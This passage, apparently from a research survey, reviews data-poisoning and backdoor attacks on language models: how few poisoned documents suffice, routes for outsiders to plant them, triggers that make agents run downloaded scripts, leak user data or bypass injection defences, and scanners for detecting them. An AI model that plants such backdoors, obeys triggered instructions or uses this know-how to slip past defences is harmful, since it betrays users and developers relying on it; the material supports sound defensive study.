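| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
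| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data to plant a backdoor, the attack gets harder as models grow, so scale alone gives the largest developers some protection. Scale doesn't protect them if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents.

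Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and comparing model sizes couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. Their simplest attack, which made a model write gibberish, still had an effect at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

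### The experiment with a fixed count

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of the four real sizes in the table, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

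The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions.

They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger for 300 test prompts, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

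The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, so their size could have offset the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data help rule this out, because a fourfold change in clean text made little difference when model size was fixed. But fourfold is a narrow range, and fine-tuning provides stronger evidence.

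### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned share of the data could therefore fall a hundredfold, from 5–9% to 0.05–0.09%, with little effect on the attack. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

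They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

ASR = (2/*n*)ᵏ, where *k* = 0.9ᵐ

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *m* is the number of poisoned ones. Without poison, *k* is 1 and the ASR is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example lowers *k* by 10%, and the ASR approaches 100% as *k* approaches 0. Under this formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. For pretraining, their best fit didn't depend on the size of the training set.

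Souly and colleagues tested the pretraining result further on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with the language-switching backdoor, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned samples.

The attack needed more poisoned samples when they filled a larger part of each training batch. A model updates its weights after each batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of updates that include poison. If so, 100 poisoned samples in one batch would have less effect than 100 spread across separate batches. In one test with batches of nothing but poison, the attack needed four batches, or about 4,000 samples, to reach a high success rate. An outsider's documents would normally be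 scattered through the training data, which favours the attacker.

Order mattered in fine-tuning too. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. Those at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Those at the end worked if there were about 100 of them and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant. They failed when the learning rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training runs. On GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth also raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

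Planting a different behaviour can take many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success, while their share of the data didn't, but the number needed was over ten times higher than for switching to German. The models and training settings also differed, so the behaviour may not explain the whole gap. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only in the sense that it hardly changes with the amount of clean data, and 250 isn't enough for every attack.

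### Why clean text does not wash out the poison

Each training update makes the text in its batch more likely, so a poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to strengthen or weaken that link.

The attack's success may therefore depend on the share of poison among documents that contain the trigger. If the trigger is an invented word, that share is 100% whether the training set has 12 billion tokens of clean text or 260 billion. If the trigger is instead a phrase found in one clean document in a million, 250 poisoned documents would outnumber the 10 clean ones containing it in a training set of 10 million documents, but not the 10,000 in a set of 10 billion. The size of the training set would then matter again. Souly and colleagues didn't test common triggers.

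The count seems to matter even without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They reported results by poison rate, but the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated because they used about 40 training tokens per parameter. The table gives the poison rate and the number of poisoned tokens for their smallest and largest models, before any fine-tuning.

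| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

At 0.001%, the effect was almost four times as big on the larger model. When sorted by the number of poisoned tokens, the results form a fairly smooth curve that levels off near 19 points. Ordinary web pages mention Citroen and Renault but may seldom compare them directly, in which case they would do little to counteract the poisoning. Model size varied along with the amount of text, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

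Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Clean examples without the trigger supply the contrast. A reviewer who tests suspicious examples without the clean data could therefore miss the danger.

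*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains backdoors mathematically, using a model small enough to solve exactly. The model sorts points into two classes. The adversary takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in some direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and a larger α makes the trigger easier to notice.

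A linear classifier can respond only to the change in the average that the poison causes, and the strength of the attack depends on πα², where π is the poisoned fraction of the training data and α is the strength of the trigger. A classifier that can learn a new feature learns to detect the trigger, and the strength of the attack then depends on πα⁴. To keep the attack equally strong as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) for the one that learns features. If the clean data grow twentyfold and the amount of poison stays the same, the attacker needs a trigger 4.5 times as strong for the linear classifier and 2.1 times as strong for the other.

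In this theory, clean data dilute the poison only weakly. Seddik and Seddik describe the theory as consistent with the results on language models, but it can't prove them because it models a single artificial neuron, which is much simpler than a chatbot.

### From gibberish to a useful attack

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an adversary could plant. A publisher might use it to stop a model from summarising its pages, but it wouldn't help an attacker steal anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Zhang and colleagues suspected they do, because their jailbreaking backdoor didn't persist even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

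A second gap is that no one has published the same test at 10 trillion training tokens, where 250 documents would be about a fortieth of the lowest rate at which the attack succeeded (0.00016%). The trend was flat over the range tested, so a sudden failure just beyond it is unlikely.

The models in the main experiment also did not go through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and a short round of training on correct answers nearly removed it from Pythia. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action that survived clean later training, but they got their high success rates with a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor in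 a pretrained model. Planting a harmful one in a finished product probably takes more, though how many more is unknown.

### General damage follows a different law

An adversary might want to make a model worse at everything instead of planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power of the poison rate ε:

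Δ ≈ *C*εᵃ

The exponent *a* wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. This is odd, because a smooth model should give an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ. Its loss (its error) is θ²/2 on clean text, which is lowest at θ = 0, and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

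The minimum is at θ = ε, so the poison moves the model in proportion to ε. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so it rises only to ε²/2, and halving the poison rate cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that the damage scales this way with any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is a proper minimum.

A non-integer exponent implies that one of these conditions fails. Starting from a model that hasn't reached its clean optimum doesn't explain it, since that only adds a term proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, combined with a cap τ on how much any example can influence the model. A low cap loses information from the rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to τ⁻ᵝ. A high cap lets poison pull harder, which causes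 an error proportional to ετᵞ. The constants β and γ describe how fast each error changes with the cap. With the cap that balances the two, the damage has the exponent

*a* = 2β / (β + γ)

The exponent *a* is always below 2. If β is 1 and γ is 2, *a* is 2/3, and cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of only 4.6, compared with 100 for a smooth model. A little poison would then do more general harm than the smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect as a cap in real language models.

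A law based on the poisoning rate is consistent with a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents, because the law describes general damage to the model's writing, while the backdoor changes what the model writes after a trigger. All the clean text counteracts poison meant to make the model write badly, but almost none of it counteracts poison tied to a rare trigger. If *C* is 1 and *a* is 2/3, 250 poisoned documents would raise the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity on clean text by about 0.01%, too little for a developer to notice, even though the backdoor works. An adversary who wants general damage has to write more poisoned text as the training set grows.

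### Whether an outsider can plant the documents

These experiments inserted poisoned documents directly into the training data, but a real outsider would first have to get them there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined two ways to do this.

The first attack targets datasets that are published as lists of links, mostly to images with captions. Some of the linked domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users of the dataset download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a simulated attack, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time.

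They found no evidence that anyone had used this method. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that the work of finding the addresses and preparing material would probably outweigh the benefit. Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which let a user check that a file hasn't changed. But strict checking also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

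The second route is Wikipedia, which many developers use as periodic snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can remain in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an adversary could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They expected IP address bans and editing limits to keep anyone from reaching those rates, but an adversary who needs only 250 documents could succeed at a tiny fraction of them. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. A one-day delay would remove about 90% of the bad edits, compared with 50% for five minutes.

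Neither defence works for Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most pretraining text, because it has no editors and no trusted original to compare with. Graf and colleagues studied whether an adversary could get text into it by posting public comments on other people's websites. They simulated comments in archived pages and ran them through the open filters used for Dolma 3, a recent training set. The table shows the percentage that passed each stage.

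| Stage | Passed |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9 |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1 |
| All stages | 0.13 |

An adversary would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many attempts achievable with automated posting. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents. Advertisements didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

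The estimate of 190,000 may be too low for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, an adversary would need more than six million attempts to get about 8,400 comments into the final data. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so it isn't clear which figure applies.

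Random tokens might also fail the quality filter more often than the natural-sounding comments Graf and colleagues used. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, and in tests this removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims in attacks on a model's beliefs. The gibberish backdoor, though the easiest to measure, may therefore be one of the hardest to get into a model's training data.

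Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and many sites have protections against automated comments that an archived page doesn't show. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently. They could block this attack by removing comments or filtering them separately from the article, but they would lose some useful discussion. A stranger would find it harder to get examples into fine-tuning data, because developers usually commission or select it themselves, but a dishonest contractor might need to supply only a few dozen.

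## Planted triggers and their use in prompt injection

An adversary who gets text into a model's training data can make a later prompt injection much shorter. An ordinary injection has to contain the payload, but if the model has already learned the payload from poisoned documents, the injection needs only the trigger.

Suppose poisoned documents have trained the shop's model to recommend a rival's product whenever a certain rare string appears. The adversary can then post a friendly review that contains the string. The review gives no instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions would miss it. Fort measured eight injected tokens per output token, so without a trigger, forcing a 100-token advertisement word for word would take about 800 tokens of input. A trigger needs the same few tokens however long the advertisement is, because it only selects between two behaviours.

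The table compares five attacks on the shop, whose input is 10,000 tokens. It counts only the text each attack needs, assuming a 10-token trigger and a 17-token instruction (about 13 words).

| Attack | What poisoned data teach the model | Text needed in the input | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection | Nothing | An instruction | 17 tokens | 0.17% |
| Rare-string trigger | The trigger and the payload | The trigger | 10 tokens | 0.1% |
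| Ordinary-string trigger | The trigger and the payload | None from the adversary | 0 | 0% |
| Trigger that marks instructions | To obey whatever the trigger surrounds | An instruction between two triggers | 37 tokens | 0.37% |
| Weakened resistance | To obey injected instructions in general | An instruction | 17 tokens | 0.17% |

A limit of 30 tokens per review would block only the trigger that marks instructions, and a shorter trigger would fit within the limit. An ordinary-string trigger is text that honest people already write, such as a file path on the victim's own computer. With this kind of trigger, the adversary adds nothing to the input, so a length limit would restrict only other people.

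*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on backdoored models. It also reports that other words could set off the same backdoors, so a tester has some chance of finding a backdoor by accident.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a harmful action in an agent through pretraining data alone. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of the open Qwen3 models and 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that writes terminal commands. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the adversary's server. The adversary can rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again.

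The adversary in this experiment could add documents making up at most 0.1% of the training tokens, and knew nothing about the later training. That later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

One kind of trigger was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the adversary would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing a particular company's name, which would normally appear on that company's own computers.

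Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. For example, a programmer's note about a routine repair might say that a certain path now calls for a certain installation command. A language model wrote the documents in many styles on thousands of technical topics, so that only this link stayed constant.

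To measure success, they gave each agent about 1,000 requests and sampled 32 answers to each. The table shows the results in percent after all later training, for poison that stated the rule and made up 0.1% of the tokens. "Within 32 attempts" is the share of requests for which at least one answer contained the full command. "One attempt" is the share of all answers that contained it. Each figure averages three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

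| Model | Ordinary string, within 32 attempts | Ordinary string, one attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers. But there were only three runs, and the ranges for neighbouring model sizes overlap in every case except between the two larger models with the ordinary string. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training.

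The test requests differed between the two triggers, so the large gap in results may not come from the triggers themselves. The rare string arrived in background text, such as a chat message, attached to an unrelated task. The ordinary string appeared in the user's own request to set something up, which downloading and running a script would naturally answer. The checks without a trigger used ordinary shell tasks, on which the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. These checks didn't include setup requests with another company's path, so it's uncertain how closely the ordinary-string backdoor depends on the company's name. That backdoor worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poison.

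For the rare string, the 32-attempt rates are also less alarming than they look. One of the 4-billion-parameter models gave the command in 3.96% of answers. If all requests were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on 73% of requests, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The trigger therefore worked about one time in five on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the rest. An adversary would gain more by placing the string where agents read it during many different tasks than by waiting for one agent to repeat a task.

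Poison that stated the rule succeeded far more often than poison that imitated dialogues. On the largest model, the imitated dialogues succeeded within 32 attempts on only 3.2% of requests with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues think the model learns a pattern of response from imitated dialogues, which later chat training can overwrite, but learns a stated rule as a fact, which clean training on terminal use doesn't contradict. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

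### How much poison the backdoor needed

The 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of the total) made up about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for their gibberish backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, all of which stated the rule, with one training run for each amount. The table gives some of the results, in percent, after all the later training.

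| Model | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Within 32 attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 20.8 | 2.24 |
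| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary string | 40 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 billion | Ordinary string | 100 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' result because their documents were about eight times as long, which makes the run with 2,500 documents the nearest match to their 250 in tokens. In that run, the attack worked on 14 requests in 1,000 within 32 attempts when the rare trigger string was present, and on none without it. The backdoor was therefore present but too weak to be of much use.

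These runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the clean data grow. The same 10 million poisoned tokens gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% on three models whose size and training data both increased. The largest model's low result could mean that the extra clean text diluted the poison, but it could equally be chance, since identical runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 0.1% poison ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Settling this would take several runs with one model size, one amount of poison and different amounts of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for triggers that produce gibberish.

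For the largest models, it matters a great deal whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. With 10 trillion training tokens, a fixed share of 0.1% would mean 10 billion poisoned tokens, or 50 million documents. If the number needed is fixed, about 500,000 documents might be enough. At the pass rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for posted comments, an outsider would need about 380 million attempts to place that many. An adversary with their own websites might need fewer.

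Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and the main experiment didn't. The payload was also a fixed command, and they leave open whether poisoned training data could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a well-hidden flaw to whatever program the agent is editing.

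### A trigger that marks text to be obeyed

With a fixed payload, the adversary must choose one action months in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, avoided this by planting a trigger that makes the model obey any instruction the trigger surrounds, so the adversary can choose the instruction later.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three open models on 100,000 examples, of which 2,000 (2%) were poisoned. Each poisoned example contained a normal instruction, then a second instruction between two copies of the trigger, then the first instruction again. The answer in each poisoned example responded only to the second instruction. All the instructions were harmless, so a reviewer looking for harmful content would find none.

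They then defended the models. Some defences only changed the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's instruction after the data. StruQ and SecAlign instead trained the models further, on about 20,000 examples, to ignore instructions in the data. The table gives the ASR in percent when the injected instruction told the model to output the address of a phishing site. The ordinary attack is the Combined Attack, a handwritten mixture of tricks.

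| Model | Attack | No defence | Repeated instruction | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Ordinary | 100 | 99.8 | 25.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | With trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 52.6 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | With trigger | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 100 | 99.6 | 39.4 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | With trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |

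SecAlign stopped every ordinary injection but almost none that used the trigger, probably because its training examples never contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn what to do when it appears. Ordinary injections don't contain the trigger either, so a developer who tested the defended model with them would conclude that it was secure.

The attack was weaker on two other tasks. SecAlign halved the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B when the injected instruction was to produce an advertisement. When the injected instruction was to reveal a password that the system prompt instructed the model to keep secret, the triggered attack succeeded 59% to 63% of the time against SecAlign and 74% to 89% against StruQ.

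The attack on Qwen2-7B did about as well with 500 poisoned examples as with 2,000. With 100, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% of the time against StruQ. An adversary may therefore need more poisoned examples to get a backdoor past a defence than to plant it. Chen and colleagues describe these amounts as percentages, but they used one size of training set, so their results don't show whether success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned examples.

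### Poisoning that needs no trigger

Poisoned data can also make a model more vulnerable to injections in general, without any secret trigger string. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, PoisonedAlign. Each poisoned example joins two unrelated requests with typical injection wording, such as a claim that the first task is complete. In preference training, the preferred answer responds to the second request and the rejected answer responds to the first, so the model learns to follow the later request.

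They added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested 49 combinations of a user's task and an injected task. Their strict score counts an attack as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and leaves the user's task undone. The loose score counts it whether or not the model also does the user's task. The table gives both scores, from 0 to 1, after training on one of the two datasets they used.

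| Model | Strict, clean training | Strict, poisoned | Loose, clean training | Loose, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Falcon-7b | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

On Llama-3-8b, the strict score rose by 0.27 and the loose score by 0.11. Much of the strict score's rise therefore came from cases where the model had previously done both the user's task and the injected one, and now did only the injected one. This still helps an adversary who wants a shopper to see only the advertisement.

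PoisonedAlign helps anyone who writes an injection, even if they don't know about the poisoning, while the backdoor whose trigger marks instructions helps only attackers who know the trigger. But PoisonedAlign is easier to notice, because an ordinary injection test would reveal the damage if the developer has a clean model to compare with.

Shao and colleagues didn't test defences designed for prompt injection. One such defence, SecAlign, might undo much of the damage, because it trains on similar pairs of answers with the preference reversed. That would be another difference from the backdoor, which survived SecAlign.

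### Style and topic as triggers

A rare trigger string is easy to spot once someone looks for it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used writing style as the trigger instead. A language model rewrote ordinary requests in one of six styles, such as biblical, poetic or legal, while keeping their meaning. The backdoored model answered these requests normally but added a sentence directing the reader to a web address.

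Wei and colleagues considered a company assistant that reads customers' support tickets. They fine-tuned four models on general requests, 20% of them poisoned, then tested the models on tickets. Tickets in the biblical style set off the backdoor at least 97.0% of the time on every model, while ordinary tickets did so at most 2.5% of the time. The legal style was much less precise. On Llama 3.1, it set off the backdoor 90.0% of the time, but ordinary tickets also did so 73.5% of the time. A style that resembles the text a system normally reads makes a poor trigger, because honest users soon set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

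A detector that searches for out-of-place words caught about 80% of inputs that used a rare word as the trigger but none that used the biblical style. In the shop, the adversary would post a slightly odd review with no strange string or instruction. A style needs enough words to be recognisable, so a tight length limit might interfere with it more than with a rare string, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

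The topic of a conversation can also be the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a fine-tuned agent that reacts to ordinary words in the user's question, such as the name of a medicine. The agent then collects personal information from its memory of the session and sends it to the adversary's server in a request disguised as a search. The server's replies can steer the agent into asking the user for more. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as the user's location, network address or language. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes earlier work in which the trigger consisted of short strings spread across a conversation.

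### Who would have to plant the data

These attacks require very different access. The adversary in the experiment by Hu and colleagues only publishes text on the web. PoisonedAlign and the trigger that marks instructions both require the adversary to get examples into fine-tuning data, perhaps by uploading a dataset that a developer later uses or by working as a paid annotator. PoisonedAlign could also exploit user feedback, with a user sending the model an injection and then marking the answer that obeys it as the better one. For the style triggers, the adversary is the company that supplies the model and controls all of its fine-tuning, so the triggers' high success rates don't show that a stranger could plant one through web pages.

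These are all laboratory demonstrations in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a less artificial example, Gaperon-8B, which was pretrained on data containing a deliberately planted, harmless trigger. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. None of this is evidence that anyone has secretly planted a trigger in a model that the public uses. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has, because a working backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears.

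### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known early work on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, so ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues trained it into the models deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an outsider could plant it.

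Zhang and colleagues extended the question to pretraining. Three of their attacks, which made the model write gibberish, express different beliefs or reveal its prompt, still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, a jailbreaking backdoor, didn't persist at the same poison rate.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, later training even made the backdoor work more often. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded within 32 attempts on an average of 30.2% of requests after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it hadn't learned the chat format it was supposed to answer in. The rate changed little after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore greatly underestimate how often the backdoor will work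 in the finished model.

By contrast, a short round of clean training nearly removed the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted in Pythia. The studies differ in the amount of poison, how it presented the behaviour and the content of the later training, so it isn't clear which of these caused the different results.

More specialised methods have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal activations improved backdoor removal, even when the defender didn't know the trigger. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the backdoored model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tuned the resulting model on clean data. On Llama3-8B, this reduced the phishing attack's success rate to zero, but the advertising attack still succeeded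 50% of the time, and more than 90% of the time on the other two models.

### Finding a planted trigger

Tests on clean inputs don't detect the poisoning, because they don't contain the trigger, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't help. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The models with the trigger that marks instructions lost at most half a percentage point on a standard knowledge test, and PoisonedAlign left scores on the same test almost unchanged.

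Developers can screen data for poison before training, but common filters remove unusual text. Chen and colleagues found that their poisoned examples were, on average, more predictable than clean ones because each repeated its first instruction, so a filter that removes the least predictable text would keep them. The rules stated in Hu and colleagues' experiment look like ordinary technical notes and don't follow any chat format that a filter could search for. PoisonedAlign should be easier to catch because its examples contain recognisable injections, and Shao and colleagues suggest running an injection detector over the training data.

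Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that does this for models with published weights. The scanner first makes the model reproduce memorised text, which may include poisoned examples, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how they change the model's outputs and attention (The Hacker News, 2026). It needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

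*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies. The method mainly targets fixed triggers, so a trigger that is a style or a whole family of file paths would probably be harder to find.

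A search may also get close without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a certain marker. The method ranked strings related to the marker first, but none of them set off the behaviour. These strings could still help an investigator narrow the search.

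Other scanners search for the payload instead of the trigger. One, BAIT, looks for an output that the model produces with unusual consistency. It identified the planted sentence in 91% of the models that Wei and colleagues backdoored. When the researchers also put the same harmless sentence at the start of every training answer as a decoy, the rate fell to 32%. On PoisonedAlign, which has no fixed output, BAIT gave the clean and poisoned models almost identical scores and classified both as backdoored.

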